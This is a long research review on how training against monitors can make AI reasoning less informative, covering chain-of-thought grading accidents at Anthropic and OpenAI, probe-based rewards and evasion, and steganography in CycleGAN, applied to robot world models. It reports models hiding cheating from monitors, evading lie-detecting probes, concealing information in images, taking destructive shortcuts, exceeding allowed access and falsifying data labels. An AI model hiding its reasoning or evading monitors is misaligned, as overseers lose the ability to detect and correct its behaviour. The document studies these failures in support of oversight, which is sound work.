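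Baker and colleagues recommended that developers avoid applying strong optimisation pressure to the chain of thought, even if behaviour then improves less. They called this loss a "monitorability tax". OpenAI adopted a policy against grading its reasoning models' chains of thought.

### When only the answer is graded

Such a policy still allows a developer to grade the final answer, as long as the grader can't see the reasoning. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, a paper at the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, identifies two ways in which this grading can change the reasoning, even though a model gains nothing directly by tidying up text that nobody scores.

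In July 2025, lukemarks, jacob_drori and colleagues reported an earlier version of the finding in *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT (Research Note)*. They trained language models in toy environments and penalised a model for mentioning in its answer that it had completed the task by a certain kind of cheating. The model stopped mentioning the cheating in its reasoning as well. The same happened when they penalised other properties of the text, even ones relevant to completing the task.

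The training rule shows how this can happen. Let $x$ be the task, $c$ the chain of thought and $y$ the answer. Let $T(y)$ be the reward for doing the task and $P(y)$ the penalty from a monitor that reads only the answer. A basic policy-gradient method, which makes text more likely in proportion to the reward that followed it, changes the model's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(T-P)\left(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(c\mid x)+\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x,c)\right)\right].$$

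The first mechanism is generalisation through shared parameters. The same network writes the reasoning $c$ and the answer $y$, so when it learns to leave cheating out of its answers, it may also leave cheating out of its reasoning, even if no score favours that change.

The second mechanism arises because the chain of thought comes before the answer. The penalty multiplies the gradient for the chain of thought too, although the monitor never read it. Suppose a model cheats equally often whether or not its reasoning mentions the cheat, but its answer admits the cheat 60% of the time when the reasoning mentions it and 10% of the time when the reasoning doesn't. If each admission loses one point, reasoning that doesn't mention the cheat scores half a point higher on average, so training makes such reasoning more common.

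Each mechanism has its own remedy. In "mind and face" training, one model writes the reasoning and another writes the answer, so what the second learns about presentation doesn't alter the first model's parameters. "Reward targeting" leaves the penalty out of the update to the reasoning:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[T\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(c\mid x)+(T-P)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x,c)\right].$$

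Task success still affects how the reasoning is trained, but the monitor's rating of the answer no longer does. According to *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, the two remedies improve the combination of monitorability and task performance over ordinary training. Neither remedy addresses both mechanisms, because with separate networks the penalty still affects the update to the reasoning, and with targeted rewards the reasoning and the answer still share parameters.

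Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, listed reservations in the discussion under the note by lukemarks and colleagues: the cheat needed little or no reasoning, and there was only one task, so the model could learn a narrow rule for it. These reservations are about how far the result extends, rather than whether the reasoning changed without being graded.

Some world action models have the same structure. They generate a video first and derive the actions from it, so the video takes the place of the chain of thought in the formula. If engineers used an imperfect monitor to penalise only the actions, training would also favour whatever kind of video tended to come before approved actions, whether or not it was accurate. The equivalent of reward targeting would be to keep the penalty out of the update to the video. This is an inference from the equations, and nobody appears to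 have tested it on a robot.

### Whether obfuscation carries over to new tasks

One way to test Shah's worry about narrow rules is to train a model on some tasks and look for obfuscation on others. Researchers did this in 2026 with two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. They adapted four sets of multiple-choice questions in which extra information pointed to a rewarded answer. In the first set, the extra information was a leaked, incorrect grader score, and in the second it was the user's opinion on a factual question. The third set leaked a narrow set of test cases that faulty code would pass. The fourth rewarded the morally corrupt choice because it benefited the user.

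The model was told to ignore the extra information but was rewarded for answers that followed it. A second language model penalized text that revealed this hack. The penalty applied to the chain of thought in some training runs and only to a summary written after it in others.

Each run left out one of the four sets. The researchers rotated the omitted set and repeated the procedure with four random seeds. They mixed in 800 ordinary exam questions to keep the models from changing in unrelated ways. They also tested every model on a fifth set, never used in training, in which a user stated a false and dangerous medical belief.

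When training penalised the chain of thought, the models hacked at close to the maximum rate on the training tasks, while the monitor flagged almost none of the reasoning. On the omitted set and the medical questions, the models kept hacking and detection stayed near zero. Penalising only the summary also led to obfuscated reasoning on new tasks. In one medical example, the model expressed doubt in its reasoning about basic first aid for burns, then chose the essential oils that the user believed in.

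During training, the extra information had always appeared between special tags, so the models might have learned a rule about the tags. The researchers therefore rewrote the held-out questions as ordinary prose. For the 8B model, obfuscation carried over when the set omitted from training was the code questions or the leaked scores, but not when it was the questions with users' opinions. Runs that omitted the moral choices gave inconsistent results. The near-zero detection rates come from the clearest of four runs, which the researchers chose to show.

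The design also made hacking the only way to earn the task reward, so it is no surprise that the models continued to hack. The new finding is that their reasoning stayed uninformative even on subjects where nobody had penalised it. If imagery behaved the same way, an engineer who penalised videos of falling cups might also get misleading videos of hot pans, and wouldn't discover this by inspecting the penalised task alone.

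### Anthropic's accidents

The researchers in those experiments chose the penalty and knew where it applied, but companies that train large models don't always know when chains of thought are being graded. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) disclosed that a technical error had given the reward code access to chains of thought in about 8% of the reinforcement-learning episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model. The episodes came from three areas: operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering tasks. In some cases the code with access included preference models, which are trained to predict which of two responses people would prefer. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

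A grader can see a model's reasoning without penalising it. A program that only checks whether a spreadsheet contains the right total would give the same score whatever the reasoning said, whereas a preference model might score a response lower for objectionable reasoning. Anthropic did not know whether the error had significantly affected the model's reasoning, but thought it plausible that it had some effect on the model's ability to reason opaquely or keep secrets.

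Anthropic's other tests don't settle whether grading chains of thought led Mythos Preview to hide its reasoning. In SHADE-Arena, an evaluation in which a model does an ordinary job while secretly carrying out a side task, Mythos Preview succeeded undetected about 3.8% of the time when using long chains of thought, compared with about 0% for earlier models. But it was also far more capable than those models, so grading may not have caused the increase. When Anthropic replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, its performance didn't fall, so it evidently wasn't storing information in the exact wording, at least in mathematics. The paraphrase test can't detect reasoning that the model left out altogether.

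Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes the error as one of several. Redwood is a nonprofit that studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are untrustworthy. A separate, earlier error had exposed Opus 4.6's reasoning to the reward in less than 0.01% of samples, concentrated near the end of training. Claude Opus 4's reasoning had also been exposed, apparently because Anthropic had not clearly decided whether it wanted to avoid this.

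The authors thought that checking 100 random samples of what the reward code received would probably have caught the larger error. If 8% of samples are faulty, 100 random ones have about a 99.98% chance of including at least one, compared with about 1% if only 0.01% are faulty. They also proposed an automatic test that changes the chain of thought, leaves the rest of the episode alone, and checks whether the reward changes. Engineers could do the same with rendered rollouts by swapping the video and recomputing the reward. This would detect accidental grading even if no one had listed the video among the reward's inputs.

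Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guessed that Anthropic's models reveal less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do, largely because of training, but that the accidents are not the main cause. He suspected that the models don't distinguish sharply between reasoning and answer, so pressure on answers also affects the reasoning through the same shared-parameter mechanism. He expected training mainly to affect whether a model writes down thoughts it doesn't need, not to improve its ability to think without writing.

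A model may also pick up such habits from earlier models whose reasoning was graded, even if its own never was. Early in training, Anthropic had Mythos Preview imitate transcripts from previous models, which had learned from older ones. Some models further back in this chain had incentives to keep harmful content out of their reasoning.

### OpenAI's accidents

OpenAI built a system that searches its training runs for cases where graders were accidentally given a model's chain of thought, and found some. *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports that this happened in some of the training for GPT-5.4 Thinking, the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3 mini and GPT-5.4 mini. GPT-5.5 was unaffected. The investigation found no clear loss of monitorability, though OpenAI couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. OpenAI kept its policy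 against grading chains of thought because it expected that enough pressure on them would eventually degrade monitorability.

OpenAI shared a draft with Redwood Research and added information in response to its comments. Redwood's resulting assessment, *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, examined two main pieces of evidence: the affected graders gave similar rewards whether or not they could see the reasoning, and a general score for monitorability stayed about constant during the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and found the score unaffected, but it did not do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

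The score comes from tests introduced in OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), which also studied how monitorability changes with reinforcement learning. They measure whether a monitor can infer facts about a model's behaviour from its reasoning. A large, general loss of monitorability would have shown up in the score. Redwood Research therefore accepted that the evidence rules out a huge effect, and said it removed about 80% of the extra concern about deploying the models that news of the grading would otherwise have caused.

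What remained was the possibility of a narrow effect. The review imagines a model that mentions power-seeking goals in 0.1% of the affected episodes and receives a lower reward only in those. The affected grader was used in 1.5% of the episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking, so the penalty would apply to

$$0.015\times 0.001 = 0.000015$$

of all episodes, or about one in 67,000. (The review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently through a slip in the multiplication.) Over a long training run, the model might still learn not to mention those goals. The average behaviour of the grader would hardly change, and neither would the monitorability score, which doesn't depend on such rare remarks.

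Whether so little pressure could have this effect depends on how much training there was, which OpenAI keeps secret for commercial reasons. The reviewer supposed, for illustration, that a whole run might contain ten trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. If seeing the reasoning changed the grader's judgement in 1% of the affected episodes, there would still be 1.5 billion tokens of training with some pressure on the reasoning. That could be more than almost any published experiment has used to study how quickly obfuscation develops.

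OpenAI tested this by training models with direct rewards for properties of their reasoning, such as sounding more confident. Several amounts of training were too little to change those properties substantially. All but one of the experiments applied such rewards to more samples than the training of any of the released models had. Redwood Research found this convincing for the properties tested. But rare mentions of bad goals might respond to training at a different speed, so Redwood asked for experiments on those in its review.

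The reviewer put the chance that grading had suppressed mentions of power-seeking goals, or something similarly worrying, at perhaps 3%. Even then, the reasoning would probably still reveal a harmful action while the model was carrying it out. The developers would mainly have lost early evidence of what the model was inclined to do. Similarly, a robot arm's videos of its imagined futures might still show a cup falling whenever the arm was about to knock one over, but no longer show the many abandoned plans in which cups fell. An engineer would have seen from those plans that something was wrong.

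The review also acknowledged that the published evidence would not convince a reader who assumed OpenAI had selected it to reassure people. It warned against focusing only on direct grading of chains of thought, because pressure on answers and imitation of earlier models might do more damage than these small accidents.

### Reduced monitorability in GPT-6 Astra

Results from OpenAI's next large model gave some support to that warning. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, September 2026) reported that Astra's chains of thought reveal its misbehaviour less reliably than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the difference came from shorter reasoning, which left out or weakened the evidence a monitor needs and was sometimes almost empty. Astra was also better at following instructions about what its reasoning should look like.

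OpenAI was "fairly confident" that significant direct grading of the reasoning had not caused this, and was still investigating the cause. Astra's control over its reasoning grew during reinforcement learning, which OpenAI had not seen in earlier models. Astra can also do much more than its predecessors without writing any reasoning. A capable model may need to write less. If so, not grading the reasoning removes one source of damage but doesn't guarantee that the reasoning stays informative.

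Another suspected cause was the architecture. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) reported that safety experts were alarmed by looped transformers, networks that pass their intermediate results through the same layers several times before producing the next piece of text. These networks can do more computation without putting it in writing. Several experts worried less about Astra than about the precedent, since other companies might take the technique further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability. OpenAI was "quite confident" that architectural changes did not explain the difference in control over the reasoning.

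Astra's less informative reasoning doesn't by itself meet the definition of obfuscation, which also requires the bad behaviour to continue. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, OpenAI's monitor raised 34 flags for serious misbehaviour by Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra may have misbehaved less, or the monitor may have missed more, since Astra was harder to monitor even with its reasoning and actions combined.

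Counting the bad actions directly avoids the problem. OpenAI reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, did this in a simulated research task. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo still didn't regard Astra's low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about its alignment, because the testing period was short and Astra's reasoning often mentioned that it was being tested. On the evidence so far, Astra became harder to monitor and probably also behaved better in several settings. That combination differs from what Baker and colleagues found, and it could also occur with a video monitor. A better planner might knock over fewer cups while its videos became less useful for predicting the remaining accidents.

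OpenAI said that for future models it was looking for training methods that encourage monitorability without rewarding obfuscation, and for alternatives such as monitors that read internal activations. It also said it would not accept a further loss of monitoring beyond some limit, which it did not state, unless it had new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations.

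### When obfuscation appears, and whether it requires intent

The deliberate experiments show that training against a monitor can produce obfuscation. In most cases where it did, cheating earned more than honesty, so the task reward conflicted with the penalty in Kaufmann and colleagues' sense, and the model could cheat without writing about it. The amount of training also mattered. Baker and colleagues saw better behaviour before they saw obfuscation, and in several of OpenAI's later experiments, grading pressure did not substantially change the reasoning.

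Anthropic tried to remove the conflict when it corrected a fault in Mythos Preview. During early internal use, the model had sometimes taken destructive shortcuts or given itself more access than its task allowed. Anthropic added training environments that penalised these actions and gave no reward for finishing the task, so taking a shortcut covertly would have earned the model nothing extra. A robot's designers could similarly use some training episodes only to teach it to leave the cups standing, with no reward for reaching the kettle.

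Whether a model needs its chain of thought is harder to change. In work from 2025, Emmons and colleagues found that models obfuscate less often when they can't carry out the bad behaviour without their chain of thought. OpenAI similarly saw no sign that Astra could conceal reasoning it needed inside unrelated text. These findings suggest robots that derive their movements from imagined video would be less likely to hide their plans. The same reasoning doesn't apply to a Dreamer agent, which doesn't need its decoded images to act.

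All of these results could occur without the model wanting to deceive anyone. Suppose an agent cheats silently in one attempt out of a hundred and openly in the rest. If silent cheating earns more reward, each update makes it a little more common relative to open cheating, until most of the cheating is silent. This can happen even if the agent doesn't know that a monitor exists. Astra sometimes misleadingly described a way around a coding restriction as ordinary tidying of the code, but OpenAI noted that even this wasn't necessarily deliberate.

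The findings also do not exclude intent. Astra sometimes writes in its reasoning about how it will be graded or monitored, and in one test, just telling it about a monitor made it write disproportionately less. A model with that kind of knowledge could in principle adapt to a monitor without having been trained against it. A robot's world model usually writes nothing, so an experimenter would have to examine its latent states to find out whether it represented its monitor.

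## Experiments in which detectors of internal states were part of the reward

Language models also have latent states, called activations, which are the numbers that a network's layers compute while it processes text. A probe is a small classifier that uses activations to estimate one property, such as whether the model is lying. A world model's decoder is similar, but it produces a picture. Both are learned readouts of a network's internal state, and both can be wrong. A penalty for rendering a falling cup is therefore a penalty on a readout, and the closest evidence on its effects comes from language models that lost reward whenever a probe detected lying or cheating.

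### Learning which lies the probe misses

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, built a dataset of 65,000 example questions to an assistant, each paired with a truthful answer and a lie that contradicted information in the assistant's instructions. Truthful answers scored 1, lies that a lie-detecting probe caught scored −1, and lies that it missed scored 2, to represent raters who prefer a lie when they don't notice it. They then trained a second network to predict these preferences and used its predictions as the reward for a small Llama model.

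If the probe catches a share $p$ of lies, a lie picked at random scores on average

$$2(1-p)-p = 2-3p,$$

which is less than 1 whenever $p$ is above one third. A probe that catches 57% of lies should therefore make honesty pay. Yet the model trained with such a probe lied in 93% of its answers, because it had learned to tell the lies that the probe missed. With a probe that caught 95%, the trained model lied in 8% of its answers.

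The training method affected how easily the model could find these blind spots. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each question, so it can learn from the rewards which of its lies go undetected. With direct preference optimisation, which learns from a fixed pair of answers, the rate of lying stayed below 25% at realistic detection rates.

How often the model lied also depended on the strength of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty, which grows as the trained model's output probabilities move away from the original model's. With a probe that caught about 70% of lies, a weak penalty led to undetected lies in around 90% of answers, while a strong one brought lying close to zero.

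The probe read only the original model's activations, which training didn't change. The trained model couldn't evade the probe by changing its own activations, so all of the evasion came from the text it wrote.

### The Obfuscation Atlas

Cundy and Gleave had rewarded undetected lies by design. Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues (2026), in *The Obfuscation Atlas*, wanted a task in which cheating would arise by itself. They asked models to write short functions, and each prompt included the test that would determine the reward. One task was to add up the cubes of the first $n$ odd numbers, and its test checked that the answer for $n=2$ was 28. A correct function computes $n^2(2n^2-1)$, but a model could also pass by hardcoding, which here means writing a function that always returns 28. Further tests, which didn't affect the reward, showed whether the model had hardcoded the answer.

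The researchers trained their probe without any examples of hardcoding. They took conversations containing true and false statements, added the question of whether the model had responded truthfully, and filled in the answer "Yes". The probe learned to distinguish an honest "Yes" from a false one by the activations at that word. They then trained the models on a reward of the form

$$T(y)-\alpha\,s(h)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

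where $T(y)$ is the reward for passing the test, $s(h)$ is the probe's score for the activations $h$, and the last term is the KL penalty for drifting from the original model $\pi_0$.

To find out how a trained model had escaped the probe, they also ran its text through the original model and applied the probe there. This gives four possible outcomes:

| Outcome | What the model writes | Probe on the trained model | Probe on the original model, same text |
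|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | A general solution | No alarm | No alarm |
| Open deception | A hardcoded answer | Alarm | Alarm |
| Obfuscated activations | A hardcoded answer | No alarm | Alarm |
| Obfuscated policy | A hardcoded answer, usually with a justification | No alarm | No alarm |

Obfuscated activations appeared even without a probe penalty. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*, a July 2026 post that reviews these experiments in detail, describes training in which a length penalty made hardcoding the most rewarding solution. Before training, the probes rated the hardcoded answer as more deceptive than the honest one in about 99% of random pairs (an AUC of about 0.99). After training, the AUC was between 0.38 and 0.66, where 0.5 is guessing. Adding a probe penalty didn't make this change larger.

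A new probe trained on the coding task itself still detected hardcoding perfectly, so the information had not disappeared. The share of responses that called hardcoding acceptable had also risen, from 10–40% to 45–65%. The models may have stopped representing hardcoding as dishonest. That would be a change in standards rather than a concealed plan, but a monitor that relied on the old probe would miss the cheating either way.

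The probe penalty produced obfuscated policies. One model described returning the expected number as common practice. Another supplied a function with a warning to the user that it was a hack for a single test. These answers evaded the probe, but a person reading them would have noticed the hardcoding at once.

Larger values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ made honest policies more common, and at $\beta=0.1$ the researchers obtained them reliably. When both penalties were high enough, the four models they studied passed the full set of tests about as often as models trained without any incentive to hardcode. According to the conference abstract of *The Obfuscation Atlas*, strong penalties "reliably yield" honesty. In the abstract on the website of FAR.AI, where several of the researchers work, the wording is "can yield".

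### A score in the reward and a gradient through the detector

Taufeeque and colleagues also proved that the kind of training they used doesn't directly teach a model to disguise its activations. Leaving out the KL term, suppose the aim is to maximise the expected value of $T(y)-\alpha\,s(h_\theta(y))$, where the activations $h_\theta(y)$ depend on the model's parameters $\theta$ as well as on its response $y$. The full gradient has two parts:

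$$\mathbb{E}\left[(T-\alpha s)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\right]-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta\, s(h_\theta(y))\right].$$

The first part is the ordinary policy-gradient update. If the model hardcodes 28 and the probe fires, this part makes the model less likely to write that answer again. The second part changes the activations that accompany a given response, so the probe's score could fall while the model goes on hardcoding 28. If the probe is linear, the second part moves the activations directly against the one direction that the probe measures.

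Policy-gradient methods treat the probe's score as a plain number, so no gradient passes through the probe into the network. Engineers introduce that gradient if they add the score to the loss and backpropagate through the probe. *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems*, a post from March 2026, gives an intuitive argument against doing this, which is that gradient descent can turn one representation slightly much more easily than it can rebuild the many circuits that produce cheating. In *Toy model of activation obfuscation*, a small network trained this way kept using a feature that its probe could hardly detect, though the task could not be done without that feature.

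Leaving out the second part of the gradient doesn't keep the activations fixed, because they depend on the same parameters as the responses. It also doesn't prevent the model from learning to evade the detector through its responses. Baker and colleagues' model learned to evade its text monitor without any such gradient.

### The dispute over training on internal states

Almost nobody in the debate on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post, recommends backpropagating through a detector that developers need for oversight. Participants disagree about whether using the detector's score as a reward is safe enough.

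Opponents start from the rule that developers should never train a model on the methods used to find out how it reaches its answers. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz popularised this rule in 2025 under the name "the most forbidden technique". The reason, which Eliezer Yudkowsky gave in 2022, is that training against a detector of bad thoughts favours both better thoughts and bad thoughts that are harder to detect.

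Goodfire, an interpretability company, used probes as rewards in training a Gemma model. It trained the probes to identify factual claims in the model's answers, judge whether they were true, and grade the model's corrections. According to *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*, the trained model hallucinated 58% less than the original when run together with the probes, and the probes still worked after training. During training, the probes read a frozen copy of the original model, as Cundy and Gleave's probe had.

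Supporters argue that training against an accurate probe mostly reinforces honest behaviour. *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* gives a hypothetical example of 32 responses, half of which cheat. If the probe catches 95% of the cheating, about 16 honest responses and one undetected cheat escape the penalty.

That ratio can change as training continues. If an undetected cheat earns $\Delta$ more reward than an honest answer, the best policy under a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ satisfies

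$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{undetected cheat})}{\pi^*(\text{honest})}=\frac{\pi_0(\text{undetected cheat})}{\pi_0(\text{honest})}\;e^{\Delta/\beta}.$$

Suppose the original model produces one undetected cheat for every 10,000 honest answers, and $\Delta$ is 0.4. With $\beta=0.1$, fully optimised training ends with about one undetected cheat for every 180 honest answers. With $\beta=0.04$, it ends with about two for every honest answer. Without a KL penalty, undetected cheats eventually replace honest answers, provided they occur during training. This dependence on $\beta$ may explain why the KL penalty mattered so much in the experiments, and it makes the result harder to extend to the largest models. Cundy and Gleave doubted that strong KL penalties are practical for those models, since developers of reasoning models use smaller and smaller penalties.

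Short experiments may also miss rare forms of evasion. In *Steering RL Training* (2025), ariaw and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on programming problems in which it could overwrite the function that tested its code. It cheated 79% of the time without intervention and 0% with a probe penalty, even though the probe was only about 80% accurate during training. Each run had 200 updates. If each update used 256 responses, as the reported settings suggest, a form of cheating that occurred once in 10,000 responses would have appeared about five times in a run. In runs where cheating did emerge under other monitors or interventions, monitor accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points, and the researchers saw possible signs of evasion. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, which used a model of the same size and a similar coding task, later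 confirmed that models can learn to evade even highly accurate monitors. Its improved monitors still reduced cheating from 70–100% to 0% in two other tasks, medical conversations and biography writing.

Both sides want some detectors kept out of training, but they disagree about how independent those detectors would remain. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* argues that developers can hold back probes trained on other data or other layers, and fit new ones later. By contrast, if a model moves its reasoning out of the text, all text monitors fail together. *When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows* supports part of this argument. After training against a text monitor had made the reasoning look harmless, probes that were not used in training still detected the cheating.

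In the comments on *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals*, a February 2026 post, one critic expected evasion learned through rewards to work against more probes than evasion learned through a gradient, since a gradient targets one specific probe. Another warned that companies would adopt the technique if it seemed to stop cheating, even without a trustworthy detector in reserve. The post advises against retraining a probe every hundred steps or so, because that might teach the model to avoid representations that any probe can read. Taufeeque and colleagues found that periodic retraining had little effect on how often their models were honest, which is some evidence against this concern.

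The supporters' evidence is strongest for tasks with an easy honest solution, such as writing a short program or admitting ignorance of a fact. When Gupta and Jenner instead rewarded models for the behaviour that a probe detected, roughly 30% of the evasion came from changed activations. The probe penalty may therefore be safe for tasks that the model can do honestly and riskier for those it can't.

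### Which result each world-model design would inherit

The likely effect of penalising a world-model agent's rendered rollouts depends on which parts of the agent the gradient updates. The following comparisons are based only on the agents' designs, and nobody appears to have tested them.

If a Dreamer agent's world model is frozen and the monitor's score is only a number in the policy's reward, the agent is in the first situation. It most closely resembles Goodfire's set-up, because training the policy can't change how the latent states encode a falling cup. Training would probably produce either an honest policy or an obfuscated one, such as a policy that has the arm shove the cup where the camera can't see it. If the world model keeps learning from new recordings, its latent states may drift as activations did in *The Obfuscation Atlas*. But the decoder also keeps training on those recordings,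 whereas an old probe doesn't change.

Steven Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, gives a general argument for this separation. He thinks training ordinary language models against detectors of their internals is almost certainly a bad idea. But in the brain, as he describes it, beliefs and desires are separate and learn in different ways, so a reward that depends on beliefs doesn't directly change those beliefs. A world model that learns only from prediction errors, alongside a policy that learns from rewards, has roughly this structure. Byrnes later added that if the system happens to find a deceptive plan that doesn't set off the detector, the reward will make that plan more common. One commenter thought the scheme plausible for spatial tasks such as moving an object from one place to another, which would include tasks with cups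 on a table, but not for caring about other people's mental states.

If engineers add the monitor's score to the world model's own loss and backpropagate through the decoder, the agent is in the second situation. The gradient can then directly change the world model so that the decoder no longer shows the falling cup but the policy can still use that information. The prediction loss is the main force opposing this change. *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* gives some indirect evidence that it helps to anchor a model's representation of its situation, as the prediction loss does. A KL penalty applied only to the prompt, not the answer, kept cheating below 3% in three tasks where standard training led to rates of up to 100%.

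The language-model experiments don't cover an intermediate design, in which engineers pass the gradient through a frozen decoder and a frozen dynamics model into the policy alone. This can't change how the latent state encodes a fall, but it pushes the policy directly towards the actions that most reduce the monitor's score. These include actions that exploit errors in the world model, so the policy should find such errors faster than it would with a plain reward.

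In a world action model, the video is an output, like text. A score used only as a reward should therefore affect the model much as penalising a chain of thought does, with some drift because one network produces both video and actions. Passing the gradient through the generated frames would let training alter the video directly. An agent such as MuZero, with a decoder fitted afterwards, most closely matches a language model with a probe, because nothing in its ordinary training keeps the latent states readable by that decoder.

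### One number and a whole image

A probe returns one number, while a colour image of only 64 by 64 pixels contains 12,288. A falling cup changes many of these numbers over several frames as it tilts, its shadow moves and the water spreads. Training would have to change all of these effects consistently to hide the fall from a careful viewer, but it might lower an automatic monitor's score by changing only the few features that monitor relies on. Because the monitor reduces the whole video to one number before the penalty applies, the extra detail helps most if somebody else inspects the images with a different method.

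The readouts also differ in what keeps them accurate. Taufeeque and colleagues' probe had to detect a new kind of cheating using a general concept of deception, and the way the models treated that cheating changed during training. A decoder is trained on camera images, and an engineer can check its picture of a standing cup against the real table.

However, the KL penalty worked because the original language models were mostly honest, so staying close to them kept the trained models mostly honest too. A robot policy that first learned from careful human demonstrations has a comparable starting point. A Dreamer agent that learns from scratch starts with random movements, and a penalty for drifting from those would only keep its behaviour close to random.

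## Experiments in which image generators hid information or fooled a judge

Researchers have found that image generators that learned to satisfy a judge can produce pictures that pass inspection but still mislead. Some pictures carry information too faint for anyone to see, while others openly show something that the judge misreads. These experiments show how training can make an image misleading, but they can't show whether bad behaviour continues behind a harmless image, because an image generator doesn't act on its pictures.

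### Photographs hidden in maps

The oldest example involves CycleGAN, a method for translating between two kinds of image without matched pairs of examples. In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (steganography means hiding a message inside something that looks ordinary), Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. One network, $F$, turned a photograph $x$ into a map, and another, $G$, turned a map $y$ into a photograph.

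The outputs had to look real. Two further networks, called discriminators, learned to tell generated images from genuine ones, and $F$ and $G$ learned to get past them. Each network also had to undo the other's work, so training kept this sum small:

$$\|G(F(x))-x\|+\|F(G(y))-y\|.$$

The hope behind this second loss is that $F$ will record the content of the photograph in the visible elements of the map.

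The reconstructed photographs included details that were not visible in the maps. One original showed a white roof with a pattern of black dots. The map showed the roof as solid grey, yet $G$ put the dots back in the right places. Nearly every photograph gave a similar result.

Both losses are needed to produce this. Suppose two photographs differ only in the colour of a roof, so that the same map is correct for both. If $F$ draws identical maps, $G$ receives the same input for both photographs, and at least one reconstruction will be wrong. If $F$ draws the roof in its real colour, the discriminator can reject the map, because genuine maps don't show roof colours. But $F$ can also change some pixels by too little for the discriminator to detect, and $G$ can learn to recover the colour from those changes, so that the map looks right and the reconstruction succeeds.

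To test this explanation, Chu and colleagues boosted the local contrast of a generated map, which revealed a fine pattern in areas that had looked blank. Adding random noise of about three brightness levels out of 256 to the map, too little for a viewer to notice, disrupted the reconstruction almost as much as stronger noise did. Saving the map as a JPEG, a format that discards faint detail, also ruined the reconstruction, while noise that varied little between neighbouring pixels had hardly any effect. Most of the information was therefore in the faint pattern rather than the visible map. The researchers also edited a tree into a photograph at two places, recorded how each edit changed the map, and added both changes to the original map. $G$ turned the resulting map into a photograph containing both trees.

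The second network, $G$, also adapted, becoming more sensitive to faint patterns while $F$ learned to write them. For almost any map, the researchers could find a small change that made $G$ produce a photograph of their choice, and the change they needed shrank as training went on.

An image has a lot of room for such patterns. If each of the 12,288 numbers in a 64-by-64 colour image can stay the same or move up or down by one brightness level, the image can carry at most

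$$12{,}288\times\log_2 3\approx 19{,}500\ \text{bits},$$

or about 2.4 kilobytes. A network would have to learn to use this capacity, and compression would destroy much of it, but telling an action network whether to push gently or hard takes only one bit. *When Do Covert Channels Emerge?*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, found that the latent codes of common image generators can also carry information invisible in the picture, and that detecting it depends heavily on what the monitor can access.

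### World models with similar incentives

CycleGAN's map had to look right to a judge while also giving a second network details that the judge would have rejected. Some world-model agents could face the same two demands, although this is an inference from their designs.

The closest match is a world action model that generates a video first and derives its actions from it. If training penalises videos of hard pushes but still rewards the arm for reaching the kettle quickly, the model could generate a video of a gentle push containing a faint pattern, and the action part could learn to push hard in response to the pattern. A model that generates video and actions jointly has a similar incentive, but its action part uses unfinished predictions of the video, so the signal might never appear in the finished video. In a simulator like that of Yuan and colleagues, where the policy receives predicted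 camera images, the incentive would arise only if engineers trained the world model and the policy together on both the task and the monitor's verdict.

Dreamer and MuZero agents have no reason to hide messages in decoded images, because none of their other networks reads them.

CycleGAN also weakens the argument that robots that derive their movements from imagined video would perform worse if they hid their plans. $G$ depended completely on the map, but the information it needed was mostly invisible. A video that a robot relies on could likewise guide its arm through details that no viewer notices. Editing only the visible motion might then barely change the robot's actions, whereas light noise or compression might change them a great deal.

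Ordinary training data makes this less likely, because camera recordings contain no secret patterns. An action network that learns only from recordings has to rely on what the camera shows. Freezing that network before adding the penalty would stop it from adapting to the video generator the way $G$ adapted to $F$. The generator might still find faint patterns that the frozen network happens to respond to, but this should be harder than developing a shared code when both networks train together.

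### Filtering out the signal

Utz, Weise and colleagues (2023), in *Focus on Content not Noise*, encountered the same problem when they used CycleGAN to produce training data for a program that finds cell nuclei in microscope images, which experts otherwise have to outline by hand. They drew masks, simple images marking where each nucleus should be, and CycleGAN turned the masks into artificial microscope images. In one severe case the artificial image showed a single nucleus, yet the second network recovered the whole mask, with many nuclei, almost perfectly. A program trained on such pairs would learn to mark nuclei where there were none.

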